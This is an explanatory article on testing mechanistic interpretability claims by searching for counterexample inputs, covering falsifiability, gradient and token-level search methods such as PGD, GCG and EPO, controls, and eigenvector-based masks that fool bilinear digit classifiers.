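# Testing claims about neural network mechanisms, read from the weights, by searching for inputs that break them

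## What is a mechanism claim read from weights, and how can one input refute it?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. They make claims about parts of the network, such as that one unit multiplies two quantities or that a group of units tracks whether a quotation is still open. Most researchers reach these claims by running the network on data and observing it. Some instead study the network's weights, the numbers it stores, and work out from them what a part must compute. Claims read from weights tend to cover a very wide range of inputs, so they can be tested by looking for an input on which the network does something else.

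### Networks, weights and inputs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each class, such as each digit from 0 to 9. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next.

The numbers pass through a series of layers between input and output. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

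A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers have to look for it.

A network's training examples come from some source, such as scans of handwritten digits or files of Python code. Some inputs are common in that source, some are rare, and others are practically impossible. Researchers call this pattern of frequencies the input distribution. A network also returns an answer for inputs that the source would never produce. For example, a digit classifier gives ten scores for an image of television static, just as it does for an image of a 7.

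An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice changes the classifier's answer. The same technique can test a statement about a network. In adversarial search, a researcher uses an optimization program to adjust the input until the network's behavior departs from the statement as far as possible.

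### Reading from data and reading from weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) is a good example of the data-based approach, even though its subject is weights. To learn when a single weight matters, the researchers used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see whether the output changes. For each weight, they set it to zero and ran the original and altered models on the same text. A language model then wrote a short Python function describing the places where the predictions had shifted most. A description passed if restoring the weight only at those places recovered at least 75% of the performance lost to the ablation, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

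Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then rescored each description on ten fresh slices of text from the same distribution. One of their test models, from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Its training holds about 99% of the weights at zero so that each unit has few connections. In that model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that reliably met the threshold, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. These figures are rates for one kind of text, so they would not be refuted if somebody found a bizarre string on which one of those weights did something outside its description.

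A reading from weights starts elsewhere. The cleanest case is the bilinear layer, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used because it leaves out the fixed rule that ordinary layers apply to each sum. Each of its hidden units forms two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j$$

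Here $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the two lists of weights belonging to unit $a$. The grid of numbers $w_{ai} v_{aj}$ shows how strongly each pair of inputs contributes to the unit's value, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the network. The equation is algebra, so it holds for every $x$, including inputs that no dataset contains. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Someone reading a line of code can see that it returns `a * b` without running it on any numbers.

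Pearce and colleagues point out that circuit analyses that depend on an input dataset may perform poorly outside that dataset's distribution. They expect structure taken more directly from the weights to be more robust, which is why reading mechanism claims from the weights is appealing.

However, researchers rarely report the complete grid. A layer with 500 inputs has 250,000 entries in each grid, more than anyone can take in, so researchers drop the small terms and describe the large ones in words. The algebra guarantees that the complete expression holds on every input, but the shortened one may fail because a term that is small on familiar inputs may be large on others.

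Claims read from weights also often depend partly on data, so "weight-derived" is a matter of degree. Researchers commonly judge a term safe to drop because accuracy on test images hardly changes without it. Gao and colleagues used examples of each task to find the relevant parts of their networks, and they thought progress on one of the mechanisms they describe would likely be difficult without such examples.

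### The four parts of a claim

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition, due to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, on which an explanation has to be falsifiable to count as valid mechanistic interpretability at all. For Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, falsifiable means that targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove the claim wrong. "This unit handles multiplication" is too loose for that. A mechanism claim that a test can get hold of has four parts:

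- the component, meaning the part of the network in question and the place where one reads its output, which we can write as $f(x)$
- the function $h$ that the component supposedly computes
- the domain $X$, the set of inputs on which the claim is supposed to hold
- the tolerance $e$, the largest error that the claim allows.

The claim is then that $|f(x) - h(x)| \le e$ for every $x$ in $X$. A counterexample is an $x$ in $X$ with $|f(x) - h(x)| > e$. If the output is a list of numbers, a distance between lists replaces the absolute value.

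Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a condition of the same form. Their $h$ is a reduced copy of the network that keeps the parts thought to matter and holds the others constant. Their domain is a collection of small regions around chosen inputs, and the copy must stay within a set tolerance of the full network throughout those regions. They require this over whole regions because a copy that matches the network at finitely many points may stop matching when one of those points changes slightly. They use a verification program to check whether any input in the domain violates the condition.

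A single input can refute a mechanism claim because the claim is stated "for every" input. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* gives the example that one black swan disproves the statement that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can conclusively verify. Someone attacking a universal mechanism claim therefore needs only one input that breaks it, however they found it and however many attempts failed first.

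A single failure cannot refute a claim about average behavior, such as the claim that the error stays within tolerance on 99% of the inputs the network receives in use. Even a thousand failures are compatible with that claim if they come from a deliberate search for failures, because such a search doesn't measure how often failures occur in use. Refuting the claim requires sampling inputs as they actually occur and counting the failures.

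Researchers do not always make clear which kind of claim they are making. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined three published circuits (small sub-networks that supposedly account for one behaviour) on the inputs where each circuit diverges most from the full model. If the only claim for a circuit is that it matches the model on average, a bad divergence on one input does not refute it, but it is a warning to readers who took the circuit for a complete account of the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among its open questions how to evaluate methods on their average and worst cases, and how to ensure that an understanding of a network's internals carries over to out-of-distribution inputs.

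### A worked example

Take a network with three inputs whose weights work out to

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 + 0.01\,x_3^2$$

A researcher reads the weights, finds a coefficient of 1 on the first term and 0.01 on the second, and drops the second. The researcher then claims that the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ to within 0.05, so $h(x) = x_1 x_2$ and $e = 0.05$. The error is exactly the dropped term, $0.01\,x_3^2$, which depends only on $x_3$.

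In the data, $x_3$ always lies between −1 and 1. The error in that range never exceeds 0.01, and the claim allows 0.05, so a million test inputs from that range would all agree with the claim. But on the input (2, 3, 10), the network returns 7 when 6 would be correct under the claim, an error twenty times the tolerance.

Whether the claim is false depends on its domain, which the researcher did not state. The error exceeds 0.05 when $|x_3|$ is greater than the square root of 5, about 2.24. The formula therefore proves the claim for all inputs with $|x_3| \le 1$, but the claim is false over all real inputs, with (2, 3, 10) as a counterexample. Without a stated domain, we can't judge the claim without guessing what the researcher meant.

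It matters here what $x_3$ is. If it is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, no image has $x_3 = 10$. If it is a reading from a sensor that sometimes sticks, the value may turn up next week. (People also disagree about whether wildly unnatural inputs should count against a claim at all.)

The same input would not refute the average version of the claim. If one input in a thousand has $x_3 = 10$ and the rest have $|x_3| \le 1$, the mean error is at most (1 + 999 × 0.01)/1000, or about 0.011, which is well below 0.05.

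### What the parts do and what they are for

"It multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$" is an implementation claim, which describes the arithmetic. Researchers usually want a more informative claim, a functional label that gives the purpose of a part, such as "detects the digit 3". Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always positive in the data and a researcher labels our network "responds when both inputs are high". The label fits everything observed, but the input (−5, −5, 0) produces an output of 25, a strong response to two very low inputs. This refutes the label for any domain that includes negative numbers. The implementation claim still holds, since −5 times −5 is exactly 25.

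Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that translates English into Spanish. In its toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron decides whether the output gets the masculine article *el*. It could be detecting doctors or men, since both labels fit every training sentence. The choice matters because only the first label would mean that the system infers gender from profession. Only a sentence from outside the training data, about a female doctor or a man with another job, can distinguish the two. The problem also occurs beyond toy data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments that found circuits with several possible interpretations.

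Gao and colleagues give an example from a trained language model, whose task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it sits inside another list. They found that an internal channel becomes active at each opening bracket. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, then averages that channel over the whole preceding text. A second head makes the model output a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold. The implementation claim is that the first head computes an average, which Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth".

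An average is a poor measure of depth when the length of the text varies. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02, although the depth has not changed. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would make the model close with a single bracket, and it did. Stray opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, a double bracket. The depth-counting label is wrong on these inputs, but they support the implementation claim, because averaging would produce both failures. Gao and colleagues had limited their confidence in the depth-counting account to "our task distribution". The failures don't contradict that narrower claim, but they refute the broader claim that the model counts nesting depth in Python lists generally.

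Labels are also harder to put into the four-part form. For multiplication, $h$ comes from arithmetic, and for nesting depth, a Python parser can compute it. But for "detects the digit 3", somebody has to decide which images show a 3, and a refutation is only as reliable as that decision.

### When the fault may lie elsewhere

Even a clear counterexample leaves room for argument about what has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with background assumptions, including assumptions about how the measuring instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

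In our example, one assumption is that the researcher reads the component's output at the right layer. The researcher may be reading it one layer too late, in which case the later layer could be adding $0.01\,x_3^2$ while the component itself multiplies perfectly. Such errors are easier to locate in networks than in natural systems, because an experimenter can rerun the same input and record the value at every intermediate point, which often shows where the error enters.

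Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction can be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune in 1846. The same move failed for Mercury, because the supposed planet, Vulcan, did not exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that such a rescue is legitimate if it yields new predictions that could themselves turn out false.

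The same rule applies to networks. The claim "The third input leaks in with a coefficient of 0.01" satisfies it because it implies an error of 0.04 at $x_3 = 2$ and of 4 at $x_3 = 20$, which anyone can check. A researcher may also shrink the domain, provided they state the new limit, such as $|x_3| \le 2$, and accept that a failure inside it counts against the claim. But if they respond to each counterexample by saying that inputs of that kind were never included, no input can refute the claim.

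## How is the search for a counterexample carried out?

Someone looking for a counterexample first has to turn the claim into a number that a program can raise or lower by changing the input.

### What the search maximizes

If a computer can evaluate the claimed function $h$ on any input, the number is simply the claim's error:

$$\max_{x \in X} |f(x) - h(x)|$$

One way to search is to maximize the difference between $f(x)$, the output of the network part, and $h(x)$, the output the claim predicts, over inputs $x$. The search succeeds once this difference exceeds the tolerance $e$. This objective suits implementation claims, such as "this part multiplies its two inputs". Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply it to language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their $f$ is one block of the model, and their $h$ is a transcoder, a more readable network trained to imitate that block.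 They measure the largest difference in any output number. The error an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst error.

Functional labels need a different objective. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature (a direction or unit inside a network whose activity they take to stand for a concept) "detects French text". Write $a(x)$ for the feature's activation. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if a separate judge, human or automatic, finds French in the text and 0 if not. There are two ways for the label to fail, each with its own search:

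$$\text{false alarms:}\quad \max_{x \in X} a(x) \ \text{ subject to } c(x)=0$$

$$\text{misses:}\quad \min_{x \in X} a(x) \ \text{ subject to } c(x)=1$$

The claim that a feature detects French could mean that it fires only on French, which a false alarm would refute, or that it fires on all French, which a miss would refute. A researcher who means only one of these should say so, and should also say how much activation counts as firing.

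Without the judge, the false-alarm search becomes feature visualization, which searches for the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. This is a good way to come up with a label, but a high activation is evidence against a label only if the concept is absent from the input.

Yes-or-no conditions are hard to optimize because they give no indication of which small change would help. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* when switching features on and off in a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. They used a smooth score to suggest changes to the text, then chose among the results by the target feature's rank among all the features. The same method works with a judge that gives a score, but the search may then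 find inputs that merely fool the judge. A second judge that wasn't used in the search should therefore check the results.

### Searching over continuous inputs

Pixels and other continuous inputs can change by tiny amounts, so a program can follow the slope of the objective. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, usually called projected gradient descent or PGD in the literature on attacks:

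$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big[\,x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\,\big]$$

$J$ is the objective, and its gradient $\nabla J$ lists how fast $J$ rises as each input number increases. The rule uses only the sign of each slope, so each input number moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$, or stays the same if its slope is zero. The projection $\Pi_X$ then moves the result to the nearest allowed input. *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a software library of attacks, credits this method to Madry and colleagues (2017). In the usual attack on a classifier, $J$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. To test a claim about a mechanism, we set $J$ to the claim's error instead.

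In the earlier example, the network computes $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_3^2$, and the claim is that it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ to within 0.05. The error is $J = 0.01x_3^2$, with gradient $(0,\,0,\,0.02x_3)$. The search starts at (2, 3, 1) with $\alpha = 1$, and each number can move at most 1.5 from its starting value. The gradient there is (0, 0, 0.02), so the first step leads to (2, 3, 2), where the error is 0.04, still within tolerance. The second step would take $x_3$ to 3, past its limit of 2.5, so the projection moves the point back to (2, 3, 2.5). The error there is 0.0625, which is above 0.05, so the claim fails.

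If we had started at $x_3 = 0$, the gradient would have been zero and the search would never have moved, even though the same counterexample may lie within reach. This is one reason to start from random points. Real networks also have many separate peaks, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that gradient methods only approximate the true maximum. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a typical image test that takes 20 steps from each of three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. That may be far too few steps, since *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that strong attacks may need thousands to measure a network's robustness accurately.

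### Searching over text

Nobody can add 0.01 to a word, so text needs another method. A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If $g$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated gain from replacing the old token there is

$$(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

If $g = (2, -1)$, the old embedding is (1, 1) and the new one is (2, 0), the estimate is $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$. This assumes that the slope stays the same between the two tokens, which it generally doesn't. So the program uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the network on replacements from the shortlist to find the best one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats this process, making one swap at a time.

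GCG tends to produce gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a price for unnatural text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda\,S(t)$$

Here $t$ is the prompt and $S(t)$ is its average cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising a language model finds each next token. A large $\lambda$ favours natural text and a small one favours high activation. They didn't know in advance which $\lambda$ would be most useful for a given feature, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), runs several at once:

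1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10.
2. Use gradients to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping in one shortlisted token, and run the network on all 256 variants.
4. For each $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$, and go back to step 2.

The program does this 300 times, so it tries about 77,000 variants. The search easily gets stuck, so every 30 rounds the program throws away all but one prompt and rebuilds the population.

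Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would probably miss. Activations above 5 almost always came from example-related phrases, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5, so "responds to example phrases" is a fair label only above that threshold. The search results also varied widely, with the highest activation in each of 60 runs ranging from 2.4 to 10.2.

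Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tried to make the search more reliable in *ADAPT*. They found that gradient ranking is noisy. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across GCG's shortlist, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Their method first grows prompts without gradients, by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeping the best prompts. It then improves these with both gradient-ranked and model-suggested swaps. It also keeps several groups of prompts apart so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. Across 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% and than EPO on 78.6%.

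### Letting a language model propose candidates

Swapping one token at a time works poorly when a sentence needs several changes at once. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a language model to the search. In its EPO-Assist method, GPT-4o writes new variants of the current prompts every 50 rounds, and the token search then refines them. Another version, EPO-Inpainting, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and has a language model rewrite the rest.

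EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting both usually reached higher activations than plain EPO on a set of 205 sparse autoencoder features. EPO-Assist won on 57% of features and lost on 38%, while EPO-Inpainting won on 60% and lost on 37%. Graham and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the token search, giving it each feature's published description and its strongest examples from a text corpus. It beat EPO on only 2.7% of features. For one feature with a misleading description, EPO found that it fired mostly on the number "1", but GPT-4o followed the description and missed this.

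A language model that is shown a feature's label while testing it will tend to search among texts that contain the labeled concept. False alarms are texts that activate the feature without containing the concept, so it would be better to show the model the texts that activate the feature most and ask for similar texts without the concept. A program can then measure the activations and return the scores, and the model can revise its closest attempts.

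### How constraints change the claim

Every limit on the search also limits the claim. If the search only covers inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of a particular photograph, the claim is only about those inputs. In the worked example, the search found a counterexample because it could move $x_3$ by 1.5. With a limit of 1, the largest possible error would have been 0.04, and the claim would have been true.

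The way we measure distance also affects which changes the search can make. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the projected gradient rule for a whole family of distances. Consider an image of 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the search can change every pixel slightly but can't turn a black pixel white. If instead the Euclidean length of the change may not exceed 1, the search can turn one black pixel white, but it can't change every pixel by 0.1 because the length would be 2.8.

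Requiring pixel values to be between 0 and 1 is a much weaker restriction. It excludes values that no image file can hold, but it allows images of pure static. A claim tested under this restriction alone covers every possible image.

Fluency limits narrow a claim about all token sequences to one about text that is fairly predictable under some language model. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably normal, since 12-token pieces of Pythia's training text average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Graham and colleagues accept 3 to 9, a range they chose to match human writing. They exclude very low values because those often come from repeating one word. Cross-entropy depends on the model used to measure it, so a claim about "fluent text" should specify the model and the cutoff. A penalty like $\lambda S(t)$ sets no cutoff, so someone still has to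 check that the final prompt is fluent.

Requiring fluent prompts can reverse the ranking of search methods. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features when Graham and colleagues counted only prompts in their fluency range. When Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without such a filter, GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, though they also let GCG improve six prompts independently. They found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered activations without making the prompts clearer to human raters. Requiring fluency makes sense if the claim is about ordinary text, but it seems a poor way to make results easier to interpret.

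Ladner and Althoff limit the search to the region between the activations that a sentence produces under various synonym swaps. In one example, they use 300 gradient steps and eight random starts. Most points in that region correspond to no actual sentence, so a counterexample there refutes a claim about the whole region, but the claim may still hold for every sentence that someone could write with those synonyms.

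### Controls

A confirmed counterexample refutes a universal claim without any control experiment. Researchers need controls to support further claims, such as that the search exposed a specific weakness or that the failure has a particular cause.

The simplest control is a random change of the same size. If random changes break the claim just as often, the search has shown only that the claim fails under ordinary noise. Li and colleagues compared their attacks, which alter a single token, with single-word synonym swaps. On one large sparse autoencoder, synonyms left about 69% of a text's most active features in place, while attacks designed to disrupt them left roughly 20% to 30%. This comparison favours the attacks, because the synonym figure is an average over 50 swaps, while each attack keeps the most disruptive of many candidates. A fairer control would give random changes the same number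 of tries and also keep the most disruptive.

For a stricter check, the experimenter shuffles the change that the search found, which keeps its size and values but changes the values' positions. In the worked example, the successful change was (0, 0, 1.5). Shuffling it to (1.5, 0, 0) leaves the error at 0.01, so the damage depended on which input changed.

One can also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If a method finds equally convincing labels or equally striking inputs there, its results are not evidence of anything the network learned. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders trained on random networks got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Thompson and colleagues ran a related check inside a trained network, using EPO to excite randomly chosen directions. EPO activated those directions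 more strongly than any of 1,024 random prompts or the best text from a scan of 100 million tokens. A high activation after optimization is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything. When they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better than EPO.

For labels, the most important control is to check, without relying on the feature, whether the edited text still fits the label. Even a one-token edit can change what a text is about, in which case it may be correct for the feature to switch off. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the language model's activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a review was positive. After the attacks, its miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, which is decent evidence that the attacks preserved the broad concept. But the classifier relies on activations from the same model that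 the attack manipulates, and "positive review" is much coarser than the concept attached to a single feature. Human judges avoid the first problem, but they disagree with one another.

The model's prediction may also have changed. Ladner and Althoff found that swapping one word for a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. If a feature changes along with the prediction, it may accurately reflect a model that is itself fragile.

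### Blind and theory-guided attacks

The searches described so far are blind attacks, meaning they can run without any idea of how the mechanism works. This includes searches that use gradients, because a gradient gives the direction in which to change the input but doesn't explain what the part computes. A theory-guided attack starts from an explanation of the mechanism and builds an input that should cause a particular failure. Gao and colleagues took this approach when they reasoned that a model averaging over brackets would misjudge a very long nested list. Pearce and colleagues did the same with images, using patterns they had extracted from a network's weights.

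A blind attack is better for finding errors that nobody expected, while a theory-guided attack also tests the theory behind it. In the worked example, the term $0.01x_3^2$ predicts an error of exactly 1 at (2, 3, 10), without a search. If the network's error there were 0.3, the multiplication claim would still be false, but so would this explanation of why it fails.

It often makes sense to use both, by starting a blind search from the input that the theory suggests and checking whether the error grows beyond the prediction. If $x_3$ can't exceed 2.5 in size, the theory allows an error of at most 0.0625. Finding an error of 0.2 within the same limits would mean that the researcher had overlooked another term.

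## What do attacks built from the eigenvectors of a bilinear network show?

A theory-guided attack needs a theory of what the network computes, and for most networks researchers have only a partial one. The bilinear layer is an exception, because its output is an algebraic formula in the weights. Pearce and colleagues used that formula to build patterns that cause digit classifiers to misread images. They did this from the weights alone, without training anything or running the network.

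### Why these weights can be read exactly

In an ordinary layer, the effect of one input number depends on the others in a way that is hard to see from the weights. Take a unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ and replaces negative results with zero. On the input (3, 2), raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the unit's value by 1. On (1, 5), the same change does nothing, because the difference stays negative. A layer of 512 such units has up to $2^{512}$ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own simple formula, which is too many for anyone to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call this the main obstacle to understanding networks from their weights in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a short account of the work for the web.

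A bilinear layer has no units that switch on and off. Its formula for all units at once is

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

where row $a$ of the tables $W$ and $V$ holds unit $a$'s two lists of weights and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The network then adds up the units' values, using another list of weights $u$, to get an output such as the score for the digit 3:

$$s(x) = \sum_a u_a\,(W_a \cdot x)(V_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x$$

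The table $Q$, called the interaction matrix, holds the coefficient of every product $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same product, we can share its coefficient equally between the two places in the table:

$$Q_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a u_a\,(W_{ai}V_{aj} + W_{aj}V_{ai})$$

This leaves the output unchanged on every input and makes $Q$ symmetric. A standard result, the spectral theorem, then allows us to split $Q$ into separate pieces:

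$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern of length 1, at right angles to the others. The number $v_i \cdot x$ measures how much the input overlaps with that pattern. The network squares the overlap and multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the score and patterns with negative ones lower it. No term involves two patterns, so each can be studied separately.

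The earlier example, $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_3^2$, has eigenvalues 0.5, −0.5 and 0.01:

$$x_1x_2 + 0.01x_3^2 = 0.5\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + 0.01\,x_3^2$$

For the input (2, 3, 10), the three terms are 6.25, −0.25 and 1, which add up to 7, as before. A multiplication therefore appears as a pair of patterns with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

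Because of the squares, reversing the sign of every number in any input leaves the score unchanged, and halving every number divides the score by four. Neither rule holds exactly if a layer has biases, which are constants added to its weighted sums. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their networks because this did not hurt performance.

### The patterns in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network forms 512 weighted sums of an image's 784 pixels, passes them through one bilinear layer, and turns the results into ten scores. Because the first step only forms weighted sums, each eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of pixels and can be drawn as an image.

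Many of these images are easy to recognize. For the digit 5, the patterns with the two largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative patterns are less intuitive, but they generally match features that indicate the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. For the digit 4, the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue matches a stroke that would probably turn the 4 into a 9.

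A few eigenvectors account for most of the classification. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the method, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. The top eigenvectors are also fairly stable across training runs. In the later experiments, those of separately trained networks of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

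The top pattern for a digit may not be a detector for that digit, as an example in the earlier paper shows without any attack on the network. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive pattern for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues think the network doesn't classify them as 1s because its most negative pattern for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of an image, which a 4 has. If so, neither pattern detects 1s by itself. In another case, a badly drawn 5 got about equally strong support for 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly because the negative patterns suppressed 5 the least.

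The pictures also showed a defect in networks trained without regularization (measures that discourage a network from memorizing accidental details of its training data). Their top patterns put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches. Adding random noise to the training images mostly removed the defect. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise and between 97.2% and 98.1% at the various noise levels, so it is a poor indicator of which networks rely on edge pixels.

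### Building a mask

The attack adds a fixed pattern, called a mask, to an image so that the network classifies it as a chosen digit. Using the chosen digit's top eigenvector as the mask would also excite patterns that support other digits, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

Pearce and colleagues therefore built masks that excite one pattern and cancel the effect on others. They took the top ten positive eigenvectors, placed them as the columns of a matrix $A$, and computed its pseudoinverse $A^+$, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Row $i$ of $A^+$ is the mask $m_i$. It satisfies

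$$v_i \cdot m_i = 1, \qquad v_j \cdot m_i = 0 \ \text{ for every other } j \text{ in the set}$$

Many masks satisfy these conditions when there are more pixels than patterns. The pseudoinverse gives the mask with the smallest norm, which changes the image least.

Suppose there are only two pixels and two patterns, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The pseudoinverse gives the mask $m_1 = (1, -0.75)$, whose overlap is 1 with $v_1$ and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.75) = 0$ with $v_2$. If we used $v_1$ itself as the mask, the overlap with $v_2$ would be 0.6.

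The mask now lowers a pixel that $v_1$ ignores, to cancel $v_2$. A mask can therefore look nothing like the pattern it excites. This mask has length 1.25, compared with 1 for $v_1$, and the extra length grows with the overlap between the two patterns. An overlap of 0.95 would require a mask of length 3.2.

Adding $c$ times the mask to an image $x$ changes the contribution of $v_1$ from $\lambda_1(v_1 \cdot x)^2$ to

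$$\lambda_1\,(v_1 \cdot x + c)^2$$

If the original overlap is 0.5 and $c = 2$, the contribution becomes 25 times as large. But if the overlap is −0.5 and $c = 0.5$, the contribution drops to zero. A faint mask can thus lower the term it was meant to raise. With an overlap of −0.5, the mask raises the term above its original value only when $c$ exceeds 1. This prediction is more specific than "the mask will cause errors", and one could test it by slowly increasing the strength of a mask on individual images.

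The mask leaves only the other nine patterns in the set undisturbed. It can still affect the remaining positive patterns and all the negative ones, which matter a lot in cases like the badly drawn 5. So the conditions on the mask do not guarantee that the network will choose the target digit, and an experiment is needed to measure how often it does.

### What the masks did

Pearce and colleagues tried the attack on a network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, which should have made it harder to fool. They built masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 and averaged the results. The masks lowered accuracy significantly more than copies with randomly shuffled pixels. They also made the network classify more images as a 3. Pearce and colleagues give further examples of how the masks vary between networks trained with no noise and with noise of 0.15 and 0.3.

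Another attack used the defect at the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues took a network trained without regularization and restricted the mask to outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. This mask also did more damage than the random baseline and pushed more images towards the chosen digit. They note that one could draw such a mask by hand, since the eigenvectors show which edge pixels the network relies on.

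The comparison with shuffled masks confirms that the positions of the values matter, but it is a fairly easy one for the network trained with noise, because a shuffled mask looks like the static this network learned to ignore. A smooth random pattern, or a mask built for another digit, would be a harder comparison. The rise in images classified as a 3 is better evidence, because we would not expect general damage to favour the digit the attacker chose. Pearce and colleagues did not compare their masks with changes of the same size found by gradient search, so their results don't show how close the masks come to the most damaging change possible.

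The success of the masks is decent evidence for a shortened account of the network's implementation, in which a few large patterns control the answer, so that driving one of them hard enough usually changes the classification. The complete formula holds by algebra, but this shortened account could have been wrong. The masks' success also shows that the patterns cause the network's answers rather than merely accompany them.

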